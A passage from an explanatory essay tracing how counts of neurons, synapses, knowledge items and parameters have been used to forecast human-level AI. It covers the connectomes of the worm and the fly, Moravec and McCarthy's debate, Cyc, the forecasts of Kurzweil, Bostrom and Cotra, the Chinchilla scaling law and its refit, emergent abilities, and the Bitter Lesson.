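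Good believed that a chimpanzee had almost as many cortical neurons as a person, which was a difficulty for him. The same counting later removed the difficulty by giving the chimpanzee less than half the human number.

This is fair evidence that size matters, but every animal in the comparison has wiring that evolution has tested and a lifetime of learning. When both are in place, more cortical neurons seem to go with more ability. The comparison doesn't show that the neurons could do the same without that wiring and learning. It also gives little support to the idea of a critical size, since monkeys, parrots and apes can all do useful things with far fewer cortical neurons than people have.

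### The worm and the fly

If the simulations lacked correct wiring, the obvious remedy is a connectome, a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. Claude Shannon and the writers at Life had complained in the 1960s that nobody had such a map for the brain. By 1986, the biologists John White, Sydney Brenner and their colleagues had made one for the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. They sliced worms thinly enough for an electron microscope and traced the connections of all 302 neurons by hand, finding about 5,000 chemical synapses between neurons and about 2,000 connections to muscles.

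A laptop can simulate 302 neurons, but after forty years researchers still can't reliably predict the worm's behavior from its wiring diagram alone. The diagram shows where the synapses are but not how strong they are, and it often leaves unclear whether a synapse excites or inhibits. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues at Princeton University tested how much these gaps matter. They used light to activate the worm's neurons one at a time and measured how the others responded, covering more than 23,000 pairs. The signals often did not travel as expected from the anatomy. One reason was that neurons also release chemicals that drift to cells they have no synapse with, so the wiring diagram leaves out some of the worm's connections.

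The worm is therefore a warning to anyone who hopes to copy a brain connection by connection. It has so few neurons that size is no obstacle, and for decades its map was the most complete anyone had.

Simulating the fruit fly's brain has given more encouraging results. In 2024 a large collaboration published the first complete map of an adult fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 54.5 million synapses. The researchers also estimated from the images which chemical each neuron releases, and so whether it probably excites or inhibits the neurons it connects to. Philip Shiu and colleagues used this wiring to simulate the brain with simple leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. When they activated the simulated neurons that taste sugar, the model predicted which others would respond, including the motor neurons that extend the fly's proboscis to feed. Experiments on living flies confirmed most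 of the predictions tested.

Shiu's model used neurons about as simple as CerebroSim's and had 600,000 times fewer of them, but it connected them using the wiring of an actual fly. The model counts against Markram's view that point neurons are hopeless, at least for short chains of cause and effect such as tasting and feeding. It did not learn and could not represent a fly's hunger or its past.

Janne Lappalainen and colleagues trained a model of 64 types of cell in the part of the fly's brain that detects motion. They used the connectome to set which neurons were connected and by how many synapses. The connectome did not give the strength of those synapses or how quickly each type of neuron reacts, so the researchers started with guesses and had a computer adjust these values until the network could judge the direction of movement in video clips. Although they used no recordings of neurons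 in the training, the activity of the simulated cells agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies of living flies. The cells that became sensitive to one direction of motion were largely the ones that do this in the fly.

Nobody can repeat this for a human brain yet. In 2025, researchers published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex with about 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses, and a human brain has more than a million times that volume. Agencia SINC's *El conectoma avanza, pero el cerebro sigue siendo un sistema inabarcable* reports that as these maps grow, so does the evidence that understanding a brain takes much more than mapping it. Lappalainen's network had only about 45,000 neurons, but it could detect the direction of motion.

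## Whether machines lacked hardware or ideas, and the forecasts that followed

The fourth premise, that hardware growth sets the date, holds only if machines lack hardware rather than ideas, because without the right ideas a faster computer only gets the wrong answer sooner. Hans Moravec and his adviser at Stanford, John McCarthy, argued about this in May 1976. For decades afterwards, forecasters extended hardware trends to predict when machines would match the brain, and each had to address where the ideas would come from.

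### Moravec's factor of a million

Moravec was trying to get a robot vehicle to steer around obstacles using a television camera. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976), he argued that the computers in AI laboratories were about a million times too weak to match a human brain, and that this helped explain the field's disappointing progress.

He reached the million in two ways. The first started from sight. About a million nerve fibres carry an image from the eye, which can handle ten images a second, and he thought the visual cortex was thick enough to apply a thousand simple operations to each image, such as picking out edges. The PDP-10, the usual computer in AI laboratories, needed at least 160 seconds to apply one such operation to an image of a million points. To keep up with a person, it would have to run faster by a factor of

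1,000 operations × 10 images a second × 160 seconds = 1.6 million

For the second, he counted how many different states a system can move into. If each of 40 billion neurons can switch on or off every thousandth of a second, the brain's total is

40 billion bits / 0.001 seconds = 4 × 10^13 bits a second

Every microsecond, a PDP-10 selected an instruction, a register and a memory address, which together took 27 bits to specify. That made at most 27 million bits a second, again about a million times too few.

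The second calculation is weaker. It uses 40 billion neurons, although earlier in the same essay Moravec had given animals of near-human intelligence a hundred billion. A more serious problem is that his formula treats a neuron as equally likely to fire or stay silent at every moment. Carlsmith later settled on an average of 0.1 to 1 pulses a second. At that rate neurons are silent nearly all the time, which makes them far more predictable. Allowing for this lowers the total by a factor of 90 to 700.

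Moravec expected engineers to close the gap within ten years. The price of a transistor had been falling tenfold every five years, and he thought cheap microprocessors would speed this up, so that the price would fall a thousandfold by 1986. A million dollars would buy about a thousand small computers in 1976, each a little weaker than a PDP-10, and he expected it to buy the equivalent of a million of them in 1986.

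He compared AI with the early days of flight, when inventors struggled with engines that were too heavy for their power. "With enough power anything will fly," he wrote. He thought programmers already had brute-force solutions to most AI problems but no machine fast enough to run them. He also expected faster computers to let people test rival schemes and keep the ones that worked, much as aircraft builders improved their wings once their planes could fly.

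### McCarthy's reply

McCarthy's reply, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), is dated 17 days later. He saw no guarantee that AI's ideas at the time would produce human-level intelligence even on a computer a billion times as powerful, a thousand times more than Moravec wanted. He also thought existing computers could reach human-level intelligence, and perhaps human-level vision, if someone programmed them well enough. He called the remark about brute-force solutions "simply false".

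His best argument used Moravec's own numbers. Processing one complete picture would take a thousand operations at 160 seconds each, or about 44 hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. On the KL-10, a newer model of the PDP-10, the job would take about nine hours. If a brute-force solution to vision existed, Moravec could run it overnight and show people the result in the morning.

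Moravec gave a partial answer in a later version of the essay, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978). His vehicle's program took several minutes to process each image, and he often needed tens of images to tell whether a change had helped, so a single experiment lasted hours. He couldn't reasonably try ideas that would make the program ten or a hundred times slower. If people find ideas by trying things, slow computers cause a shortage of ideas as well. But this doesn't support the claim that the solutions were already known, which he kept in the 1978 version.

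McCarthy made a concession too, allowing that the shortest path to AI might well include the million-fold increase. Their real disagreement was over whether a researcher could find the right program by thinking, without a fast machine to experiment on.

The next decade or so could not settle whether machines lacked hardware or ideas. Moravec (1998) reports in *Power and Presence* that the computers AI researchers used stayed at about a million instructions a second from 1960 to 1990. Computing became cheaper, but spending on each machine fell just as fast, from $10 million in the mid-1960s to $10,000 in the late 1980s. Either man would have predicted thirty years of slow progress on machines that got no faster.

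McCarthy never changed his mind. Moravec remembered him joking that AI needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) still held that the computers of thirty years earlier had been fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". He added that most AI researchers thought the field needed fundamental new ideas, so nobody could predict when it would succeed. His view is hard to test, because whenever a program fails, someone can say that a better one was possible. But if he was right, nobody can use hardware prices alone to predict when machines will become intelligent.

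### Minsky's million items of knowledge

Researchers who trusted programs over hardware also made numerical estimates. In 1968 Marvin Minsky estimated how much a machine would have to know. Hubert Dreyfus (1972) quotes the passage at length in *What Computers Can't Do* in order to attack it.

Minsky considered what an ordinary person knows, such as the uses of objects and facts about other people. He guessed that nobody has as many as ten areas of knowledge with more than ten thousand "links" each, a hundred with a thousand each, or a thousand with a hundred each. Each limit comes to 100,000, so he concluded that a machine would need about that many elements of knowledge to behave sensibly in ordinary situations. A million, properly organised, would be enough for "a very great intelligence". He told unconvinced readers to multiply the figures by ten.

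By this count, the hardware of the 1960s was nearly big enough. A 60-bit computer word can hold three 20-bit numbers, each identifying one of about a million concepts, so a single word could record a simple link, such as that string can pull things. The CDC 6600 had 131,072 such words in its main memory, enough for Minsky's 100,000 links, though Burck's trillion connections would have filled seven million of these machines. This makes it easier to see why Minsky could take an IBM 704 with a larger memory seriously.

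Minsky admitted that storing the facts was the easy part and that it is very hard to design a filing system that works for many kinds of problem. The philosopher Dreyfus thought the problem was more basic, because human knowledge does not consist of separate facts. He argued that a person can recognise a chair only by understanding how it relates to other objects and to people, which involves the shape of the human body, the custom of having furniture and the fact that people get tired. None of these can be understood in isolation either, so if Dreyfus was right, a longer list of facts would not have helped.

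Minsky's own estimates went up. In a later article, he put the knowledge behind a child's language alone at millions of units. *Commonsense Knowledge and Reasoning*, a section of his book *The Emotion Machine*, estimates perhaps a million items for each important area of life, or "a few dozen millions" in total. But Minsky (2005), in *Part VI. Common Sense*, a draft from the same book, still attributed most of the failings of machines to the limited ways people had programmed them, and treated talk of memory, speed or complexity as an excuse.

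### Cyc

The Cyc project came close to testing these numbers. Douglas Lenat left a post at Stanford in late 1984 to start Cyc, a system into which people would type common sense by hand. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, Lenat proposed that a program would change in kind once it knew enough about the world. This threshold resembled Good's critical size, but it was measured in facts rather than neurons.

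The facts were too obvious for any encyclopedia. In *CYC*, Lenat (1995) gave the examples that you have to be awake to eat, and that cutting a lump of peanut butter in two gives two smaller lumps, but cutting a table in two does not give two tables. According to the article's abstract, a person-century of work had by then produced about a million handwritten axioms, which was Minsky's figure for a very great intelligence. That is roughly 40 axioms per person per working day.

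Lenat had expected that after enough of this hand-feeding, the system would learn by reading and running its own experiments. In 2016, as a company called Lucid began to sell the system, he spoke of "the doneness of Cyc" in MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 years worth of knowledge finally goes to work*. In *Obituary for Cyc*, Yuxi Liu (2025) put the final totals at about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and $200 million, or just under $7 an assertion. The breakthrough Lenat kept predicting never came, and Liu found no evidence of general intelligence after forty years. Liu also complained that the company's secrecy had made matters worse.

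Cyc passed Minsky's million, then the ten million he offered to doubters, and ended with about 30 million assertions, in line with the "few dozen millions" of his later estimate. A defender of Minsky could reply that he had asked for properly organised knowledge. McCarthy called Cyc's collection "large but spotty", and it might still leave out much of what a child knows. And an assertion in Cyc may not be equivalent to one of Minsky's links. But these replies all imply that the number was not what mattered, and counting neurons went wrong in the same way.

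Moravec explained such failures differently. He thought McCarthy, Newell and Simon had made "a giant mistake" by reproducing only the conscious surface of thought. Most of what makes people clever is unconscious, he said, and needs trillions of operations a second and trillions of bytes of accumulated knowledge. Cyc's 30 million assertions, at a hundred bytes each, would take up only three billion bytes.

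### Hanson's question

In the 1990s the computers available to AI researchers finally became faster, and by 1997 personal computers ran at over 100 million instructions a second. Moravec noted that machines were suddenly reading text, recognising speech and driving across the country. He credited forty years of steady improvement in computer chess to a handful of good ideas and a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences machines could explore. IBM's Deep Blue had about a thirtieth of the computing power he ascribed to a human brain when it beat the world champion.

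McCarthy thought chess programs were making up for a lack of understanding with huge amounts of computation. He also thought the commercial contest to win at chess had done little for science, and compared it to geneticists organising fruit fly races and breeding flies to win them.

The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, pointed out that many AI researchers had avoided chess, vision and speech because they saw that computer speed limited progress there. They chose fields where they thought progress was limited by how much knowledge a program had. Moravec's examples therefore came from the fields most likely to fit his theory, and faster machines might help much less elsewhere.

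Hanson also asked why, if speed was so important, most AI researchers shouldn't be sacked and their salaries spent on supercomputers for the rest. Moravec answered with a small model in which a thousand researchers with ordinary workstations would have powerful enough machines in year 20, while ten researchers with $10 million a year each for computing would have them in year 14. But he doubted that ten people could get through enough trial and error in that time, because discoveries partly depend on luck and "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". He still called computer power the pacing factor for AI under the conditions of the day, though he accepted that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly got a hundred trillion operations a second. This claim is much weaker than the fourth premise because it makes the date depend on people as well as machines.

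### Moravec's moving target

Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, described how his forecasts had changed. In 1974 he estimated that the brain performed about 10^12 operations a second and thought a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could match that in ten years for a few billion dollars. By the end of the 1970s he no longer expected such a project, and hoped for a supercomputer in about 20 years if people worked as hard on it as the weapons laboratories did on theirs.

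For a book in the mid-1980s, Hans Moravec again started from the retina and scaled up to the whole brain by number of neurons, which gave 10^13 operations per second. He expected a $10,000 computer to reach that figure by about 2020 or 2030. In the 1990s he scaled up by volume instead, which gave 10^14, and expected a $1,000 personal computer to get there by about 2030. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, an article from the same period, predicted that cheap machines would do so a little earlier, in the 2020s.

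The forecast dates seem to move back as fast as time passes, a common complaint about AI forecasts. Most of the delay came from his giving up hope that anybody would pay billions of dollars for the machine. His hardware target rose only a hundredfold, while the price he assumed fell from billions of dollars to a thousand, a factor of several million.

Moravec's last forecast was fairly accurate. Grace (2015) estimated that a billion operations a second cost about $3 in 2015, so 10^14 would have cost around $300,000. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming graphics card released in January 2025 for about $2,000, is rated at just over 10^14. It reached that speed five years earlier than Moravec predicted, at twice his price, though the card alone does not provide a humanlike mind.

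### Kurzweil and Bostrom

The inventor Ray Kurzweil (1992), in *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, also counted connections, multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection to get 2 × 10^16 calculations a second. The Ricoh RN100, a specialised computer of the time, performed 128 million a second, so it was about 150 million times slower. He expected a personal computer to match the brain's speed by 2012 and its memory, which he estimated at 10^14 values stored at synapses, by 2019.

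The first date relies on Kurzweil's generous assumption that the number of computing elements and the speed of each would both double every 18 months, quadrupling total power. At that rate, a 150-million-fold increase takes 20 years. If total power only doubles every 18 months, the increase takes about 41 years, and the date moves from 2012 to 2033.

Kurzweil wrote that speed and memory "will not automatically result in human-level intelligence", even in a massively parallel neural network. He thought the organisation of the parts mattered at least as much, and that the network would then have to learn, which takes people a couple of decades. He hoped engineers could copy much of the organisation from brain scans.

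Nick Bostrom estimated separately when each of the two requirements would be met. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations a second. Bostrom calculated that, if speeds doubled every 12 or 18 months, the best machines would reach Moravec's figure of 10^14 between 2004 and 2008, and his own upper figure of 10^17 between 2015 and 2024. He noted that if matching the brain took ten times as much computing, the date would be only three to five years later. This may be why forecasters whose estimates of the brain's computing power differed a thousandfold could still feel fairly sure of the decade.

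He made what he called a wild guess that the software would take fifteen years, until about 2012. By then, he thought, neuroscientists might know the brain's learning rules and enough about its initial layout for programmers to imitate them. He knew from whales and dolphins that a big cortex alone would not produce human-level intelligence. He also doubted backpropagation, which trains artificial networks by passing errors back through their layers, because he thought it scaled badly beyond a few thousand neurons. Engineers later used it to train far larger networks.

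Hardware with the estimated power of a human brain arrived on time, but nobody knew what program to run on it. In a postscript added in October 2005, Bostrom noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations a second, passing Moravec's estimate for the brain. He also noted that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. In another postscript, in 2008, he gave superintelligence a less than even chance of arriving by 2033.

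### Forecasts of training and cost

In a 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, Ajeya Cotra changed what forecasters were counting. Earlier forecasts had asked how fast a machine must run. Cotra asked how much computation it would take to train one, and used biology to suggest a range of answers. At the low end was the computation a brain performs while its owner grows up. A brain that does 10^15 operations a second, the figure Carlsmith favoured, gets through

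10^15 × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 operations

in about 32 years. At the high end was a rough total of 10^41 for all the nervous systems in the history of evolution. Cotra spread her probabilities over these anchors and several in between, added estimates of how prices, budgets and algorithms would change, and got a median date of about 2050 for AI that would transform the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040, partly because she had come to think that systems able to automate AI research would be enough.

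Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, attacked the whole approach in a 2021 essay subtitled *The Trick That Never Works*. He argued that brains and computers use computation so differently that knowing how much one needs is almost no help in estimating how much the other needs, and he cited Moravec's forecasts as a warning. Cotra's wide range partly answers this objection, since she did not claim that machines would become intelligent at any single amount of computation. But because the range spans 17 powers of ten, her forecast depends heavily on her judgement about which anchors to trust.

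Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used the brain to argue for a much later date. They multiplied the probabilities of ten steps they thought were necessary for AI to do nearly all human work cheaply by 2043, and got 0.4%. They put the chance of inventing the right algorithms at 60%, but the chance of running the resulting AI for less than $25 an hour at only 16%. They thought computers were about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains and would improve no more than about a hundredfold in 15 years.

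That gap comes from their estimate that the brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 operations a second. With Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15, it would disappear. Even if the cost step were certain, the probabilities of the other nine steps would multiply to only 2.5%. Those steps include avoiding disruption from wars and regulation, and building enough chip factories and robots, so the date in this forecast depends on much more than hardware growth.

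| Forecast | Unit | Target | Date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1974 | Operations a second | 10^12 | About 1984, with an Apollo-sized project | Nobody paid for the project. The fastest supercomputer had passed the target by 1997 |
| Moravec, 1976 | Bits a second | 4 × 10^13 | 1986, for $1 million | Missed. AI researchers still had machines of about the same speed as in 1976 |
| Moravec, mid-1980s | Operations a second | 10^13 | 2020 to 2030, for $10,000 | Early. A $6 million cluster got there by 2004, and single graphics cards before 2020 |
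| Moravec, late 1990s | Operations a second | 10^14 | 2020s, in cheap machines | Met by 2025 |
| Kurzweil, 1992 | Connection calculations a second | 2 × 10^16 | 2012, in a personal machine | Missed. Only the largest supercomputers came close |
| Kurzweil, 1992 | Values stored at synapses | 10^14 | 2019, in a personal machine | Missed for working memory, though a stack of disks could hold them |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Operations a second | 10^14 to 10^17 | 2004–2008 to 2015–2024, in the best supercomputers | Met in 2005 and 2018 |
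| Cotra, 2020 | Operations in training | 10^24 to 10^41 | Median about 2050, later 2040 | Open |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023 | Operations a second | 10^20 to 10^21 | Under 1% by 2043 | Open |

### Counting synapses in 2026

The old argument was still in use in April 2026, when Wright, Wang and colleagues published *Physical Foundation Models*. They proposed building trained networks directly into materials such as nanostructured glass, which would fix the networks' parameters permanently. Part of their case for very large models is what they call the "biology counting argument". The brain has about 10^14 synapses, and its neurons are more complex than artificial ones, so they thought it reasonable to suppose that human-level intelligence may need 10^15 parameters, or perhaps 10^18 or even 10^21. They put today's largest networks at about 10^12 parameters.

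They say they do not know whether future AI will need such large models, and they set no date. Their range works out to between ten and ten million parameters per synapse, which is too wide for an engineer to choose a model's size from a synapse count. The count is more useful as a reason to keep open the option of building such large models. On ordinary computers, reading a model with 10^18 parameters out of memory once would take about 90 days at a trillion bits a second.

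### What forecasters use now

Many forecasters now start from what AI systems can already do and how quickly that is changing. One common measure is the length of the tasks a system can finish, measured by the time a skilled person needs for them. In March 2025 the research organisation METR found that the length of tasks AI agents could complete with a 50% success rate had been doubling about every seven months for six years. Forecasters can extend that trend without knowing anything about neurons, but they still have to decide what task length counts as human-level ability.

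## What size did once networks were trained

The AI agents that METR tests run on language models, which are artificial networks trained to predict text. The largest language models of known size have about a hundredth as many parameters as a human brain has synapses. Language models became more capable as they got larger, much as Good hoped a big network would if it could learn. But size was only one source of improvement, and researchers have estimated how much training on more text can substitute for it.

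### How a language model learns

A program first cuts the training text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The network takes in a sequence of tokens as lists of numbers and passes them through many layers of artificial neurons. It then gives every token in its vocabulary, usually tens of thousands, a probability of coming next. The weights start out random, so at first these probabilities are no better than guesses.

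The program compares the network's predicted probabilities with the token that actually comes next. If the network gave that token a probability p, its loss is −ln p, the negative of the natural logarithm of p. The loss is 2.30 when p is 10%, 1.61 when p is 20% and zero when p is 100%. Training changes the parameters to reduce the average loss.

The hard part of training is deciding which parameters to change. In the 1960s, nobody could reliably do this for a network's inner connections. Backpropagation solves this by working back from the output to calculate how much a small change in each parameter would affect the error.

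Take a chain of two connections with weights 0.5 and 0.4. An input of 1 becomes 0.5 at the unit in the middle and 0.2 at the output. If the right answer is 1, the output is 0.8 too low. A small increase in the first weight raises the output by 0.4 times as much, because the signal still has to pass through the second connection. A small increase in the second weight raises it by 0.5 times as much. The program moves each weight in proportion to its effect, here by half the error times that effect:

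first weight: 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.4) = 0.66

second weight: 0.4 + (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.60

The output is now about 0.40, twice what it was. A language model repeats the same procedure many times, with billions of parameters at once.

Training on text also avoids a problem that worried Turing, which was how little a pupil can learn from rewards alone. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, trained on 300 billion tokens, and each token was the correct answer to a prediction with tens of thousands of possible answers.

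People typed facts into Cyc, whereas a language model learns them in training. A link between France and Paris in the weights helps the network predict what follows "the capital of France is", so training strengthens the link. Such links are usually spread over many parameters. In 2025 Morris and colleagues estimated that GPT-type models can memorise about 3.6 bits per parameter. That is close to the 4.7 bits Bartol's team found for a synapse, though the two teams measured very different things. At 3.6 bits each, a trillion parameters would hold about 450 gigabytes.

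Raugel, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path*, compared language models with magnetic recordings of three people's brains as they listened to ten hours of audiobooks. In trained models, early layers tended to match early brain responses to a word, and deeper layers matched later ones. Untrained copies of the same models, which had just as many parameters, didn't show this pattern. The researchers also tested eight models that differed only in size. The correlation in timing rose from 0.44 at 14 million parameters, too weak to rule out chance, to 0.96 at 12 billion, and it was levelling off by then.

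This first stage is called pretraining. Developers then usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as maths problems and a program strengthens whatever led to success. Good had expected to educate his random network mainly through reinforcement, whereas language models receive it after training on a large part of the internet.

### Parameters beside synapses

The table sets some published sizes beside 10^14 synapses, the low end of the range for a human brain.

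| Model | Year | Parameters | Training tokens | Synapses per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 570 |
| Gopher | 2021 | 280 billion | 300 billion | 360 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 2022 | 530 billion | 270 billion | 190 |
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1,400 |
| Llama 3.1 | 2024 | 405 billion | over 15 trillion | 250 |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1 trillion | 15.5 trillion | 100 |
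| Leading OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models | 2026 | unknown | unknown | unknown |

Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a mixture-of-experts model. Its parameters are divided into groups, and it uses only a few groups for each token, about 32 billion parameters in all. Google's Switch Transformer, an earlier model of this kind, passed 1.5 trillion parameters in 2021. Wright and colleagues estimated in April 2026 that the largest networks had about 10^12 parameters, so the known record had stayed at around the same power of ten for five years. They also estimated that these networks were at least a million times bigger than those of the late 1990s. Nearly all of the growth therefore came before the recent leap in ability.

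The last row matters because nobody outside the companies knows the sizes of the most capable models. Some may well have several trillion parameters, but they would need a hundred trillion to match the low estimate of the brain's synapses. Even a match in numbers would not mean that a model was as complex as a brain, because a single neuron may do the work of many artificial ones, so a parameter and a synapse are not really equal units.

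### The scaling law

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's loss falls predictably as it gains parameters. They advised anyone with ten times more computing power to make the network 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Companies largely followed this advice, which is why three of the first four models in the table differ so much in size but were trained on about the same amount of text.

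The advice turned out to be wrong. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 networks at DeepMind, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. To check, they trained Chinchilla with the same amount of computation as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla beat Gopher, GPT-3 and the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing NLG on a wide range of tasks, although it had the fewest parameters of the four. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, it scored 67.5%, more than seven points above Gopher.

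They summarised their results in a scaling law:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the loss, averaged over the tokens of a text.
- E is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next.
- N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens.
- A and B are constants that set how large the penalties are for having a small network and for having read too little.
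- a and b are exponents that set how quickly those penalties shrink as N and D grow.

The original fit gave E = 1.6934, A = 406.4, a = 0.3392, B = 410.7 and b = 0.2849. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) couldn't reproduce these values in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They recovered 240 of the data points by reading colours off a published chart, and found that the original formula fitted them badly. It also implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, although the DeepMind team had used 20 for Chinchilla. One of the original paper's lead authors traced the problem to a setting that had made the fitting program stop too early. The refit gave E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658, which brought the best ratio back to about 20.

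### A brain-sized network that has read too little

The formula makes it possible to put a price on the matching count. Suppose someone had built a network with 10^14 parameters, one for each synapse, and trained it on the 300 billion tokens that GPT-3 read. Compare it with Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. (The figures are rounded, so they may be out by 0.001 when added up.)

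| | Penalty for size | Penalty for data | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original fit, 10^14 parameters | 0.007 | 0.221 | 1.921 |
| Original fit, 70 billion parameters | 0.085 | 0.142 | 1.921 |
| Refit, 10^14 parameters | 0.007 | 0.132 | 1.956 |
| Refit, 70 billion parameters | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |

The two networks have about the same loss by the original fit, and the larger one's loss is about 0.02 lower by the refit. So 1,400 times the parameters lowers the loss roughly as much as five times the data does. Adding still more parameters would hardly help, because the larger network's limited size adds almost nothing to its loss. Even an infinitely large network trained on only 300 billion tokens would have a loss of 1.914 by the original fit and 1.949 by the refit.

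The giant is also a very bad bargain. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, which comes to

6 × 10^14 × 3 × 10^11 = 1.8 × 10^26 operations

for the giant and about 6 × 10^23 for Chinchilla. The builder would pay for 300 times the computation and get almost the same predictions.

This calculation extrapolates far beyond the evidence. The largest network in the original experiments had 16 billion parameters, about a six-thousandth of 10^14. *Skaling* (2026), a comparison of scaling formulas, suggests that the Chinchilla formula's errors are roughly three to seven times as large far outside the fitted range as inside it. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that choices about how to train the models and fit the curve can significantly change the conclusions. The practical advice has held up better than the exact numbers. *Evaluating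 the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reworked the calculation under several different assumptions and still supported the advice.

The way children learn is another reason for caution. A child hears something like 100 million words by the age of 13. The original formula gives a loss of about 3.9 for a network with 10^14 parameters trained on 100 million tokens, so the network would typically give the right token a probability of only 2%. Children learn to talk from about that many words, with help from everything they see and do. The formula describes one family of networks and one way of training them, and a brain-sized machine with a better way of learning might do far more with the same text.

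Developers have since moved even further from maximizing size. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that 20 tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for a fixed training budget. A company also has to run the model for its customers, and a small model is cheaper to run, so training a small one for much longer can save money overall. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter.

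### Whether abilities arrive suddenly

A smoothly falling loss seems to count against Good's critical size, but people who tested language models on particular tasks often saw something like a critical size. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected dozens of what they called emergent abilities, which were absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. On a set of arithmetic problems that included adding three-digit numbers, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and then scores rose sharply. For LaMDA, a Google model, the rise came at 68 billion. This difference counts against a fixed critical size, because the two families needed very different numbers of parameters for the same problems.

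Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues at Stanford argued in 2023 that the scoring produced most of these jumps. Suppose a task gives credit only if all ten tokens of an answer are right. A model that gets each token right half the time will give a perfect answer about once in a thousand attempts. At 80% accuracy per token it succeeds 11% of the time, and at 95% it succeeds 60% of the time. Steady gains in accuracy per token therefore produce a score that stays nearly flat and then rises sharply. Schaeffer's team found that over 92% of the emergent abilities in one large collection of tasks appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing or close to it. When they gave partial credit for the arithmetic, the jumps mostly disappeared.

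This explains much of the pattern, but Good's argument was about when a machine becomes useful. For many jobs that depends on the all-or-nothing score, since a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong. Accuracy per token is the better measure for predicting the jump.

Later work focused on loss, a measure of a model's prediction error, rather than size. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues trained models of several sizes on different amounts of text and found that those with the same loss did about equally well on tests, whatever their size. On some tests, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below a certain point, even with smoother scoring. So there may be real thresholds after all, but a small model trained on more text can cross one that a large model trained on too little does not.

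OpenAI's own records are consistent with this. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of the company's models on a private collection of its own code. Code is more predictable than ordinary text, so these losses can't be compared with Chinchilla's. GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation, had a loss of about 0.99. GPT-4, which could reason productively in writing, had a loss of about 0.91. What Pachocki called transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared below 0.8. The whole range is surprisingly narrow when converted to probabilities. A model with a loss of 0.99 typically gives the right token a probability of about 37%, and one with a loss of 0.76 gives it about 47%.

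Pachocki stressed that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. He expects more to appear between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be. This is a serious weakness in any forecast based on thresholds, whether in synapse count or loss, because a forecaster could extend the curve correctly and still not know what the resulting machine will be able to do.

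### Computation or better methods

Moravec and McCarthy had argued about whether AI lacked computing power or ideas. In 2019 Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, took something close to Moravec's side in his essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued from 70 years of research that general methods that can use more computation had outperformed attempts to build in human knowledge. Programs had won at chess using search, and at Go using search combined with learning. In speech recognition and computer vision, learning had replaced systems that experts designed by hand.

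Sutton's lesson is about methods as well as computation, though it is often shortened to "more computation wins". In all his examples, somebody had to invent a method that could turn computation into ability. McCarthy could have called these methods the missing ideas, but they were not the kind he was looking for, since they contain almost no knowledge of how the world works and leave the machine to learn it.

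In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues analysed more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023 to separate the contribution of better algorithms from that of more computation. They estimated that better algorithms halved the computation needed to reach a given loss about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. Over the same years companies increased the computation they used even faster, and the team attributed 60% to 95% of the improvement to that increase.

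The split may be less clean than these percentages suggest. When Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested many of the best-known improvements on small networks in 2025, those improvements accounted for only a small part of the total gain in efficiency. Much of the rest came from the transformer, the design that language models have used since 2017. Its advantage over older networks grows with the amount of computation. If so, some of the best ideas of the period helped little until the machines were big enough, and R. A. Fairthorne was right to warn Good about experiments on small nets.

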